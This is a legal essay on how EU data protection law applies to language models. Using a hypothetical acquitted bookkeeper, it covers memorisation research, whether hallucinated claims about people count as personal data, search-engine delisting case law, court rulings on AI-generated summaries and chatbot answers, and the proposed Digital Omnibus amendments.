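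Hamburg's point about effort is stronger, because the judges also repeated that a means of identification does not count if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. So the outcome depends largely on how hard it is to get a fact about a named person out of a model.

### What researchers have found in the weights

The most direct evidence on named people comes from *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025), which measured which facts a model connects with which names. Staufer took 200 people from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, half with a large presence on the web and half with a small one. The study tested 15 models, with between 410 million and 70 billion weights, on each person's occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship.

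For each fact, a program wrote a sentence such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris" in eleven wordings, then made versions with about 100 other values in place of the true one. It measured how probable each sentence was under the model by adding up −log *p*, the penalty that developers use in training, over all the tokens in the sentence. Staufer writes this total as NLL.

A low penalty for "Paris" is not enough, because the model might just find Paris a likely birthplace for anyone with a French-sounding name. Staufer therefore compared the real name *h* with scrambled versions of it, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The study's formula also includes a generic "This person", but those terms cancel at the setting Staufer used, which leaves this score for a value *v*:

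score(*h*, *v*) = average NLL(scrambled names, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*)

Suppose the sentence "Marta Keel is a bookkeeper" has a penalty of 20, and the same sentence with scrambled names has an average penalty of 23. "Bookkeeper" then scores 3, the difference. If "nurse", "carpenter" and all the other occupations score less than 3, the study treats the model as having linked her to the right occupation.

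On a strict count, which requires the true value to come first in all eleven wordings, the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 passed for 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. When one successful wording was enough, the figure for well-known people rose above 80%. Staufer suggests that the looser count may be the relevant one in law, since anyone can rephrase a question. On the strict count, this LLaMA model linked no facts to three of the hundred lesser-known people, while one Mistral model linked none to 46. Staufer suspects that Mistral's developer had filtered or deduplicated the training data.

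Scrambling a name removes the clues that make sex, language or citizenship easy to guess, so the correction is imperfect and some of the "links" may be good guesses. The tester also supplies the right answer as one of the options, and a fact can score highest even if a chatbot would never volunteer it. Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, which a school bookkeeper would not. The study is good evidence that weights tie facts to the names of people with some public profile, but weak evidence about Marta Keel.

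Studies of memorised text help a little with people like her. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), earlier estimates suggest that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and do so unevenly. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists duplication, model size, rare or unique sequences and longer prompts as factors that can make training text easier to extract. The unusual name in the *Gazette* article therefore raises the risk of extraction, even if the article exists in only one copy. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a finding that approximate copies can also lead to memorisation, so three local sites that each reworded the *Gazette*'s story might have much the same effect as three reprints.

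Hamburg's claim that extraction takes a deliberate attack is weaker than it was. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) refers to work in which researchers bypassed the safeguards of deployed commercial systems at scale and recovered training text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) cites a study from the same year on extracting whole books from production models. Widely quoted books are easier to extract than a short report in a local paper, though. The synthetic-data study also notes that how much text a model has memorised word for word does not necessarily predict what it will produce in answer to plain questions. A model may be unable to recite the *Gazette* article and still answer correctly that prosecutors charged her, or it may have memorised the article's wording but not produce it in answer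 to any ordinary question.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, conclude from the memorisation research that some models are themselves personal data, so the GDPR continues to apply to them after training. For large chatbots that the public can use, this is the better view, because it does not take 25 million queries to learn where a famous politician was born. For a private individual, somebody would have to test the model to find out, and the company that trained it is in the best position to do so.

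The word "store" may be part of the difficulty. *Do LLMs store personal data?*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, treats the question in its title as the wrong one. Processing covers more than storage, so a company that can produce facts about a person on request has a problem whether or not engineers can find where those facts are.

### Whether an invented statement is personal data

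Now suppose that the weights hold nothing about Marta Keel and the chatbot invents a conviction for her. On the ordinary reading of the law, the false statement is still her personal data. The Court has held that "any information" covers opinions and assessments as well as objective facts, and nothing in the definition requires the information to be true. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would be pointless if inaccurate data could not be personal data. In *Russmedia*, the Court treated the advertisement as the woman's personal data even though it was false.

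The Board and Hamburg disagree about a model's weights, but both treat false output about a person as personal data. The Board's opinion refers to personal data that a model may yield in "accurate or inaccurate" form, because the model infers it statistically. Hamburg gives the example of someone who enters their own name in a chatbot and gets wrong information back. That person can ask for access, rectification and, where the conditions are met, erasure for the input and output. Ruschemeier adds that incorrect information can violate people's rights, just as correct information can when they do not want it published.

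IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm* contains an opposing argument, that hallucinations are unintended by-products of how a model generates text, not deliberate misrepresentations of stored personal data. This is accurate, but it only explains how the error came about. Whether a sentence relates to Marta Keel depends on its content, purpose or effect, and a landlord who reads that she stole from a school will turn her down however the sentence was produced.

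In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Meyerdierks and Jansen propose a narrower rule, under which a hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data if it appears factual but not if it appears fictional. They open with the complaint of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as the murderer of two of his children, in an answer that also contained real details of his life. The rule has some appeal because chatbots write fiction on request, and it would be odd if a user's request for a comic story about a friend triggered a regulator's duties. Readers arguably learn nothing about a person from a sentence they don't take as a claim about that person.

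The two approaches differ on some outputs and not on others:

| What the chatbot writes | Does it relate to a real person? | Does it read as fact? |
|---|---|---|
| A crime novel with a poisoner called Marta Keel | Only if details point to the real one | No |
| A satirical news item about a named mayor | Yes | Usually not |
| The wrong birth date for Marta Keel | Yes | Yes |
| An invented theft conviction for Marta Keel | Yes | Yes |

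The ordinary reading handles the novel fairly well. If a user asks for a novel about a poisoner and the model happens to choose the bookkeeper's name, nothing else connects the character to her, so the text is not about her. If the user adds her school and her acquittal, the text is about her. The fact-or-fiction rule would put this second novel outside the GDPR too, even though her neighbours would recognise her and might believe the rest of the story. Novels can also contain facts, such as a real home address, which a rule that looked at the book as a whole would miss.

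Satire can express an opinion about a real person without making a factual claim. An item about a mayor who sells the town hall to a flock of seagulls does not claim that the sale happened, but it does express a view of how the mayor treats public property. The Court held in an earlier case, about an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers, that opinions about a person can be that person's data. If somebody copies the item without its headline, the next reader may take it for news, and it is not clear whether the text would then become personal data or who would be responsible for the change.

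Article 85 of the GDPR already covers these cases. It requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including for journalistic, academic, artistic and literary purposes. Exceptions for literary work would be unnecessary if a novel about a real person contained no personal data. It makes more sense to treat the satire as the mayor's personal data and protect it as satire than to say it is not about the mayor.

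A wrong birth date raises a difficulty that the false conviction does not. An answer becomes less likely to identify anyone as more of its details are wrong. "Marta Keel, born in 1979, a bookkeeper" probably still refers to the woman born in 1981, because the name is rare. If the chatbot gives a Maria Schmidt the wrong birth year, job and town, the answer may no longer be about any particular person. The Norwegian man's complaint is much clearer on this point because the answer about him included true details alongside the false ones.

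Both approaches give the same result for the conviction, and the GDPR's special restrictions on data about criminal convictions also apply. Even under the fact-or-fiction rule, a provider should not be able to avoid this result by arguing that its chatbot carries a notice that it can make mistakes, so readers should not take its answers as fact. A newspaper that prints a corrections column still publishes news, and likewise a warning that a chatbot is sometimes wrong does not mark its answers as fiction.

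### What a "no" would change for the person concerned

If the weights contain no personal data, Marta Keel has no data protection rights over the model itself. In Hamburg's view, the accuracy principle does not apply to an LLM, and nobody can demand access to its weights or the erasure of anything in them. She could still ask the company that runs the chatbot for the inputs and outputs that concern her and have those corrected or deleted, but the company would not have to change the model.

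A finding that a model contains no personal data would also protect companies that deploy models trained by others. Hamburg holds that a company may use a model even if its developer trained it unlawfully. The EDPB accepts this only if the model is anonymous and running it involves no personal data. Otherwise, the deploying company has to make an appropriate check that the developer trained the model lawfully, for instance by looking at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement.

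How much this matters to her depends on who runs the model. If the developer also operates the chatbot, she can write to it about the outputs, and it may have to filter future ones. If the developer has published the weights, she would have to find each company that runs a copy, and some might reply that they cannot tell whether the weights hold anything about her. Burton describes a similar problem after *EDPS v SRB*. A recipient for whom the data is anonymous can neither confirm nor deny that it holds a person's data and, on the Court's reasoning, has no duty to answer a request. With a copy of a public model, unlike with Deloitte's files, she can at least ask the company to prompt the model with her name.

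The result would be stranger if invented statements were not personal data. The GDPR's rules on accuracy, rectification, erasure and access apply only to personal data, so she could not use them against the false conviction and would have to rely on defamation law. Yet she could still invoke the GDPR against a chatbot that correctly reported the 2015 charge, so a company would owe her less under the GDPR for inventing a conviction than for reporting a real charge. The rule Meyerdierks and Jansen propose avoids this for a false criminal record, because such a statement reads as fact.

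Treating the invented conviction as her personal data does not mean that the weights contain it. An access request may produce a record of the answer but no source for it, because none exists, and there may be no memorised sentence to remove. The Board's test for anonymity also covers only people whose data the developer used in training. Someone who never appeared in that data has no claim to erase anything from the model, and only the chatbot's future answers are left to correct.

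## Why a search engine's duties start with a request

The court in *Google Spain* did not directly answer Advocate General Jääskinen's warning that the ban on sensitive data would make a search engine illegal. It said only that an operator must comply within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Five years later, in *GC and Others v CNIL*, it had to work out what that meant.

### Four requests that Google refused

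The Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C-136/17* (2019) concerned four people who had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. GC had stood in a French local election while working for a mayor, and a satirical photomontage on YouTube referred to an affair between her and the mayor. By the time Google refused her request, she had left the mayor's staff and neither held nor sought local office. A 2008 newspaper article about the suicide of a Church of Scientology member mentioned AF as the church's public relations officer, a job he no longer held. Investigators had questioned BH in a case, opened in 1995, about a political party's funding. The case against him ended with a discharge in 2010, but most of the articles were from its early stages and did not mention the outcome. ED had received a seven-year prison sentence for sexually assaulting children, and one report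 of the hearing included intimate details about him.

All four complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, which closed their cases. They then went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. It asked the CJEU whether the ban on processing sensitive data and the restrictions on processing criminal data applied to a search engine and, if so, whether Google had to remove every link to such data on request.

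Google argued that the nature of its service exempted it from the ban. The judges rejected this on 24 September 2019, because the rules cover every controller and no provision exempts search engines. But they accepted that the nature of the service could affect how much Google had to do. In their view, an operator is responsible for showing a link to people who search for a name, not for the presence of the data on somebody else's page. The ban can therefore apply to the operator only through a check it carries out, under the supervision of the national authorities, after the person concerned makes a request.

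Google therefore has no duty to search its index in advance for information about people's illnesses and religious beliefs. According to the law firm Wiggin, the advocate general in the case, Maciej Szpunar, who later wrote the opinion on Gemini, reasoned that the ban could not apply to a search engine operator as if it had put the sensitive data on the pages itself.

The judges base a search engine's duties on its showing a link, but they explain only briefly why those duties start after a request. Google shows the link every time somebody searches for the name, whether or not the person has complained, so showing the link doesn't explain why the duties wait for a request. The reason is probably practical, since no company could review every page on the web before indexing it. The European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) points out that nobody has established which exception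 Google had been relying on to process sensitive data.

Once a request arrives, the operator must in principle remove the link, subject to the exceptions. It cannot rely on consent, because it does not ask for consent and a request for removal shows that the person does not agree. It may refuse if the person "manifestly made public" the data, though the person can still object on grounds particular to their situation. Otherwise it must decide whether showing the link in a search for that name is strictly necessary for internet users' freedom of information. The person's rights usually prevail, but this is less likely if they have a role in public life.

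### Reports of a case that has moved on

BH's request is the closest to Marta Keel's. The judges held that reports of an investigation or trial are data about criminal offences, even if the court never finds that the person committed one. Accurate and lawful data can also become unlawful to process as time passes, if it is no longer relevant to its purpose. For an old report that no longer matches the legal position, the operator has to consider:

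- how serious the alleged offence was, and how the case went and ended;
- how long ago it happened;
- whether the person has a public role, and how they have behaved in the past;
- how much the matter still concerns the public when the request arrives;
- what the page says and in what form, and how it affects the person.

Most of these factors favour Marta Keel. The alleged theft was not violent, the court acquitted her, ten years have passed, and she has never had a public role. The charge concerned money at a school, so it might still interest a school about to hire her as a bookkeeper, but it has little to do with renting a flat.

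The judges added a duty that applies even where the operator may keep the link. No later than when it receives the request, the operator must arrange the results so that the overall picture reflects the person's current legal position. In particular, pages that report this position must come first. This would have helped BH if any newspaper had reported his discharge. It does not help Marta Keel, because the *Gazette* never reported her acquittal and a search engine can only reorder pages that exist.

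### The legal basis for training

The rule in *GC and Others* concerns sensitive and criminal data. For all other personal data, a model developer still needs a legal basis, which in practice means legitimate interests. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes how this issue reached European regulators. In June 2024 Meta agreed with Ireland's Data Protection Commission to pause its plan to train language models on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The Irish regulator then asked the EDPB for an opinion. The EDPB issued Opinion 28/2024, which also contains the test for anonymous models described earlier.

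The Board requires a developer to meet three conditions. First, the developer must have a lawful interest that it can describe precisely and that is real and present, not speculative. Building a conversational assistant can qualify. Second, the processing must be necessary, so a developer that could build the same model without personal data, or with much less of it, should do so. Third, the interests and rights of the people in the data must not override the developer's interest.

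For this last condition, the authorities look at the possible harm, such as a model repeating private facts, and at what people could reasonably expect. It matters whether the data was public, where it came from, whether the person had any relationship with the developer, and whether they knew the data was online. A developer can improve its position by going beyond what the law already requires, for example by leaving out certain websites, respecting sites' instructions not to scrape them, or waiting between collecting the data and training on it so that people have time to object without giving reasons.

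Marta Keel has no relationship with the developer and would hardly expect a decade-old charge to end up in a chatbot. An opt-out helps her only if she hears about it. The developer's interest in a good general assistant may still outweigh hers, particularly if one local article barely changes the model's weights, but the developer would have a stronger case if it had left out court reports about private individuals.

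The Board's opinion did not analyse sensitive data, but it recalled a 2023 judgment against Meta. The CJEU held there that if a company collects a set of data as a whole and cannot separate sensitive items from the rest at the time of collection, even one sensitive item makes processing the whole set unlawful unless an exception applies. Applied literally, that rule would prohibit almost any model trained on the web.

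### What the Cologne court took from the search engine cases

Meta revised its plan and announced that training would begin on 27 May 2025. On 12 May the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court for an urgent order to stop the training. The court refused later that month, after a summary examination. heise online's *Urgent decision* reports that this judgment is final but that the parties can still bring separate main proceedings.

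The judges readily accepted Meta's reliance on legitimate interests. Meta wanted an assistant adapted to regional habits, and the judges were not persuaded that anonymised or synthetic data, or users' conversations with Meta's own AI, would work as well. In weighing the interests, they noted that the posts were already public and that search engines could find them. Meta had also removed some identifying details and given users about six weeks to object. The judges doubted that people who posted before 26 June 2024 could have expected this use, but thought the right to object protected them enough.

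Sensitive data was a harder issue. The judges accepted that Meta's training data was certain to contain some, and that the CJEU's rule on datasets that mix sensitive and ordinary data applied. Users who wrote about their own illnesses had made that information public themselves, but a friend whose illness they mentioned had not, and none of the ordinary exceptions covered the friend.

The judges drew on *GC and Others* to conclude that, at least where a company does not set out to collect sensitive data, the ban needs what heise online's *Cologne ruling* translates as "activation" by a request from the person concerned. The CJEU had twice refused to make the ban depend on whether a company was looking for sensitive information, but the judges considered those cases, one about personalised advertising and the other about online orders for pharmacy medicines, too different from AI training.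 They also argued from the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems. Its legislators wanted Europe to lead in AI and knew that large models need enormous amounts of data, yet they wrote no special rule to permit such training. The judges inferred that the legislators had not thought it unlawful.

The search engine cases therefore had almost no part in the ruling on legitimate interests, but were essential to the ruling on sensitive data. The judges thought a ban would be unreasonable because of the AI Act argument, and they avoided one by borrowing from *GC and Others* the idea that the nature of an activity can limit a controller's duties. But the CJEU limited Google's duties because of the list of results for a name, and the judges did not identify anything in training that corresponds to that list.

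They also recognised that a request achieves less once training is over. Google can remove a link at any time, but a company can remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta told them it would leave such data out of future training, so that the information would fade. They thought the danger of concrete harm was slight and left open whether to refer the point to the CJEU in main proceedings.

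The judgment gives less support to a developer that trained on the *Gazette*. The judges considered scraping the open web a much more serious intrusion than Meta's plan, because Meta's safeguards would not work there. Marta Keel, for example, has no account settings through which to object.

### Whether a model provider can claim the same limit

The case for extending the limit rests mainly on scale. Suppose a developer collects a billion web pages, and one in a hundred mentions the health, religion or politics of a named person. A filter that catches 95% of those ten million pages would leave 500,000, and a single one is enough to trigger the rule on mixed sets. No realistic filter would catch them all, and the developer cannot ask all these people for consent. Jääskinen's warning about search engines would come true for language models, unless the law expects developers to do only what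 they can.

Filters also remove information that people want. A politician's party membership is data on political opinions, and a model without any such data could not identify the party the prime minister leads. Filtering would also remove histories of religious persecution and patients' published accounts of their illnesses.

A developer, however, can do much more than a search engine. It chooses its sources, so it can leave out patient forums or court reports, and it can take weeks to filter a collection before training, whereas a search engine has to keep up with the live web. Canada's Privacy Commissioner has found that OpenAI's collection of personal information was overbroad, which assumes that the company could have collected less. The imperfect filter in the example would still have kept 9.5 million pages about people's private lives out of the model.

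A rule based on requests also depends on people being able to see what to complain about. Marta Keel can search for her own name and find the *Gazette* article, but she cannot look through a training set, so she may never send the request that would oblige the developer to act.

The phrase "responsibilities, powers and capabilities" led to a rule about requests for search engines only because Google could do little beforehand. A model developer can do more beforehand, so the same phrase should require more of it. The developer would have to filter sensitive data before training and respond to requests afterwards, but would not have to guarantee that its collection contained none. The Cologne judges gave some weight to Meta's precautions when balancing interests, but did not make them a condition for postponing the ban.

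The limit fits even less well when the chatbot answers. Szpunar justified it because Google had not put the data on the page, but the chatbot provider's own system writes the sentence about Marta Keel. The provider also has only one answer to check, rather than a billion pages, and its software could look for claims about a private person's health or criminal record before displaying the answer. In *Russmedia*, the CJEU required a marketplace to identify sensitive advertisements before publishing them, so the court does not always consider it enough to wait for a complaint. When a chatbot fetches pages, the limit suits the fetching, which is much like what a search engine does, better than it suits what the chatbot writes afterwards.

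### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The European Commission wants to settle part of this through legislation. It proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The name covers two sets of changes, one to the AI Act and one to the GDPR. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the AI Act changes went ahead separately because deadlines in that law were due in August 2026. They have been in force since July. The GDPR changes are not law.

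Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that, under the Commission's proposal, information would not be personal data for a controller that lacks reasonable means of identifying the person. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI systems, and a new exception in Article 9(2)(k) would cover sensitive data that appears incidentally in training data. The GDPR would then expressly permit what the Cologne judges had to derive from a case about links.

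Member states have changed their minds about the AI article. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported it on condition that it came with safeguards, but in April governments took a position against adding it, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. On 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, agreed a negotiating position that includes the article, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany had wanted, among other things, a prior assessment of the effects of the changes.

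*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Council's text would let companies rely on legitimate interests both to develop and to operate AI, if they weighed these against the interests of the people concerned. Safeguards and the right to object would apply whatever the legal basis. Sensitive data could be present only incidentally and as a residue, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of answers and away from third parties.

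This would be stricter than the Cologne rule, since the company would have to delete the data once it found them, even if no one had complained. It might also give a company a reason not to look for the data, unless the required safeguards include a search. An exception to Article 9 would not cover the theft charge against Marta Keel, because data on criminal offences comes under Article 10.

The Council left the definition of personal data as it is. Under its new Article 25a, pseudonymised data would instead not be personal for a third party who cannot identify the people behind it, but passing the data to someone who can identify them would again count as processing personal data. This is close to what the CJEU decided in *EDPS v SRB*.

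Campaigners object strongly to the AI article. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation". Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded the privacy group, had already warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people had entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. That is an overstatement, because the article still requires a weighing of interests. But the other main protection, the right to object, is weaker than it looks. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls it largely theoretical once a model has been trained, since there is no obvious way to remove one person's data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), by contrast, recommended adopting both of the Commission's AI provisions.

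The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It will then negotiate with the Council and Commission, and any part of the text may still change.

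## Accuracy of links, summaries and generated statements

The accuracy principle asks a company to take every reasonable step against inaccurate data. What counts as reasonable depends on what the company can do, and that depends largely on how much of the text is its own. The landlord could come across the 2015 charge against Marta Keel in four forms:

| What the landlord sees | Example | Who wrote it | What the company could check it against |
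|---|---|---|---|
| A link | "School bookkeeper faces theft charge" and a web address | The *Gazette* | Nothing, unless somebody sends evidence |
| A snippet | Two lines of the article, without the one in which she denies the charge | The *Gazette*, but the engine picked the lines | The rest of the article |
| An AI summary | "Marta Keel stole from the school where she kept the books" | The model | The article it fetched |
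| An answer from the weights alone | "Marta Keel received a fine for theft in 2016" | The model | Nothing, unless the system searches first |

### A link to a page that may be wrong

*TU and RE v Google* (CJEU, 2022) concerned links to allegedly false pages. TU ran a group of investment companies, and his partner RE was authorised to act for one of them until May 2015. Between April and June 2015, a website published three articles attacking the group's investment model. One included photographs of TU in a luxury car, in a helicopter and in front of an aeroplane. The New York company behind the site said its aim was to prevent fraud, but various publications accused it of posting hostile reports about companies and then offering to delete them for money.

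TU and RE asked Google to remove the articles from its search results, saying they contained false claims, and to remove the photographs that appeared as thumbnails in its image search. Google refused because the articles concerned the couple's professional lives and, it said, it did not know whether the claims were false. Two courts in Cologne agreed with Google. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then suggested a compromise to the CJEU. Because people in this position know whether the article is true and Google does not, they should first take the publisher to court, at least for a provisional order, if they reasonably can.

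The CJEU rejected that condition on 8 December 2022. It held that the person who wants the link removed must show that the page, or a more than minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They need only produce evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, which at this stage does not include a judgment against the publisher. If the evidence makes the inaccuracy obvious, Google must remove the link. If it does not, Google may keep the link unless a court has found against the publisher on the point.

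Google has no duty to investigate. The judges thought questioning publishers and establishing facts would go beyond what a search company can reasonably do. They also worried that a company required to investigate every complaint would remove whatever people complained about, including accurate pages that the public needs.

If a significant part of a page proves false, the usual weighing of privacy against the public's interest in information changes completely, because the right to inform does not include a right to spread falsehoods. This applies only to factual claims, since nobody can prove a value judgment true or false. "A reckless investment" would therefore be harder to remove than "an investment that lost everybody's money".

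If Google refuses a person's delisting request, that person can go to a data protection authority or a court. If Google knows that such proceedings are under way, it must add a warning about them to the search results. A search company may therefore have to add its own text beside a link to someone else's page.

None of this helps Marta Keel much, because the *Gazette* accurately reported the charge. Her better argument is still the one from *GC and Others* about reports that no longer match a person's legal position. If the headline had been "Bookkeeper stole from school", the judgment acquitting her would probably be enough evidence.

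### Thumbnails and snippets

The thumbnails in *TU and RE* raised a separate issue, because a thumbnail shows the photograph without the article. The article used the pictures to contrast the managers' luxuries with the worries of their customers and employees, but on a results page they showed only a man in front of an aeroplane.

The CJEU held that taking photographs out of their pages and displaying them is a separate form of processing, for which the search company is separately responsible. The user is looking for the picture itself, whether or not they then open the page. A company that receives a removal request must therefore judge how informative the thumbnail is without the article, taking into account any text displayed directly beside it. Google might have to remove the thumbnails of TU even if it could keep the link. If it had to remove the link, it would also have to remove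 the thumbnails, since they lead to the same page.

A snippet is somewhere between a link and a thumbnail, because the landlord may read only the lines the engine picked. If the extract leaves out Marta Keel's denial, or the date, the results page misleads him in a way the *Gazette* does not. The CJEU's reasoning about thumbnails suggests that a company should judge an extract as it appears on the screen, but the court did not decide this. It also treated photographs as especially intrusive, so a court might be more lenient about two lines of text.

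The reasoning fits an AI summary better. A landlord who reads a paragraph about Marta Keel above the list of links already has the information he wanted, like someone who searches for a picture and sees it in the results. The company has also done more than take an extract out of context, because its system has written new text.

### Summaries that the search company writes

German courts were among the first to rule on such texts. LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, decided a case brought by two related publishing companies on 28 May 2026. When somebody typed the name of their online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026 the AI Overview for that search began with "yes", confirming the suspicion. It then described subscription traps, bills for phone calls that never took place and unreachable customer service, and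 included advice on what to do. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that concerned another business and did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had produced much the same text.

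Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that the overview should be treated like search results, for which German courts hold a search engine liable only after somebody has pointed out an obvious violation. The judges rejected this argument and treated the overview as Google's own statement, because it had its own wording and structure, gave advice, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

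The judges then found that the reasons for the lenient rule did not apply. A search company cannot easily check pages whose authors it has no contact with, but it can compare a summary with its source pages without contacting anyone. People cannot sensibly use the internet without search engines, but they can do without AI summaries. The lenient rule would also have left the publishers without a remedy for claims that were false but not obviously so, because the websites listed as sources had never made them.

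Finally, Google argued that users could follow the links and check. The judges compared the overview to a magazine cover. A publisher is liable for a false headline that readers understand on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges also said the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to check every answer. The Decoder (2026) reports that Google responded to the ruling by repeating that "people can dig deeper and verify".

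The burden of proof also differed from that in *TU and RE*. Under German law on damaging factual claims, Google had to show that the claims were true, and complaints by unknown customers on review sites were not enough. The publishers lost on two points. They had not disproved the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector, which the judges did not consider damaging in itself. The other point concerned a sentence that did not appear in the overviews. The order carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It still applies although the overview has since changed, because the judges could not rule out that the algorithm would produce the old claims again.

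The ruling is a provisional order by a court of first instance, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Because the publishers had complained, the judges left open whether a duty to check the content begins only after a complaint, as it does for links. They did not apply the GDPR, because the publishers are companies. Marta Keel could rely on the GDPR, which the judges noted takes priority over national law in principle.

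Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) refused a perfume company's application against AI texts that named its brands and pointed users to cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the judges saw the texts as a search format and not as Google's own commercial communication. The texts largely stayed within the ordinary results, and every statement had a supporting link. The law firm does not think the two rulings necessarily conflict. They also concern different laws. Under trade mark law, the question is whether Google used a brand to promote goods, which has little to do with whether a sentence is true.

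These cases suggest that a summary can be accurate in two senses, by matching its sources and by matching the facts. If the *Gazette* wrote "charged" and the summary says "stole", the company can find the mistake by comparing the two texts. *TU and RE* does not excuse that mistake, because the ruling only spared Google from investigating facts outside the page. If the summary correctly says that prosecutors charged Marta Keel in 2015 but omits her acquittal, the company has no reason to know about the acquittal until she sends the judgment.

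After that, besides reordering pages, it could add a sentence saying that the court acquitted her, or stop generating summaries for her name.

### Answers from the weights alone

A chatbot that answers without searching has no fetched article to compare its answer with. Two complaints by the privacy group noyb concern such answers.

noyb filed the first complaint with the Austrian authority in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI told the complainant that it could not correct the date. It could block information from appearing in answers to certain prompts, such as the person's name, but it could not block the date without blocking everything else about the person. noyb argued that a system unable to produce accurate results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals", as Fortune (2024) reported.

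A wrong birth date is unlikely to do serious harm. The complaint matters because a birth date has one true value, which the complainant knows, and because OpenAI did not dispute the mistake but said it could not correct it. Whether engineers can now change a single fact in a model is a separate technical question. The Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that the case was not its alone to handle, and in January 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. That log still listed the case as pending in late 2025.

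The second complaint, which noyb (2025) sent to the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, 2025). The answer also gave the correct number and sex of his children and his real home town.

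Proving what happened is harder than in a search engine case. A screenshot of the answer survives, but the chat history is missing, and later attempts to get the same answer from ChatGPT failed. noyb told the BBC that Holmen's other searches that day, including one for his brother's name, might have influenced the answer. Without the history, nobody can say how much. ChatGPT had also changed. noyb accepted that it now searches the web when someone asks about a person and no longer generates the accusation against Holmen, but objected that the false information might still be in the model.

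noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to adjust the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. The Irish authority has taken over this case as well. noyb's log still listed it as pending in November 2026, and the latest entry, an update from the Irish authority, dates from June 2025.

*TU and RE* would work badly as a rule for this case. Holmen could easily show that the claim was manifestly false, but he could not reproduce it whenever a regulator asked, as TU and RE could with a web page. The company is better placed to keep records of what its system generates. If the burden of proof rested entirely on the person, a provider would benefit from answers that change every time. A more sensible rule would require the person to show that the system produced the statement once, with a screenshot for example, and the company to show what it has done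 to prevent a repeat.

### Warnings, probabilities and purposes

Chatbots usually carry a notice that they can make mistakes, but this does not satisfy the accuracy principle, according to a May 2024 report by the European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT taskforce, in which national authorities coordinated their investigations of OpenAI. Companies have argued that users know from the notice not to rely on chatbots, but the taskforce considered users likely to take the answers as fact, including answers about individuals. It still wanted providers to tell users plainly that the text may be biased or made up, but only for the sake of transparency.

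A German court reached a similar conclusion about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2025 Grok's account on X replied to a user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on public money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denies receiving any. LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited the claim on 23 September 2025 without a hearing, after xAI had offered nothing to show that it was true. The judges did not accept that users discount a statement because an AI wrote it. They pointed out that Grok described its answers as based on facts, so users would if anything give them more weight. They also found that xAI had made the statements its own by presenting them on the account.

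Another problem with a notice is that it is addressed to the landlord, who may or may not see it, but Marta Keel is the one who loses the flat, and she has no control over how carefully he reads.

The taskforce concluded that the accuracy principle applies to a language model's output, despite the technical defence that a model only produces probable text and makes no claims. It accepted that training aims at a working model and not necessarily at factually accurate information, and that the probabilistic method can lead to invented answers. Its conclusion seems right, because a method that often produces errors is a reason to take more precautions. The defence does have some force on a narrower point. The law requires reasonable steps, not perfection, so a single false sentence from a careful provider differs from a product that invents criminal records every day. noyb's position that such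 a system must not generate data about people at all goes further than the wording of Article 5 requires.

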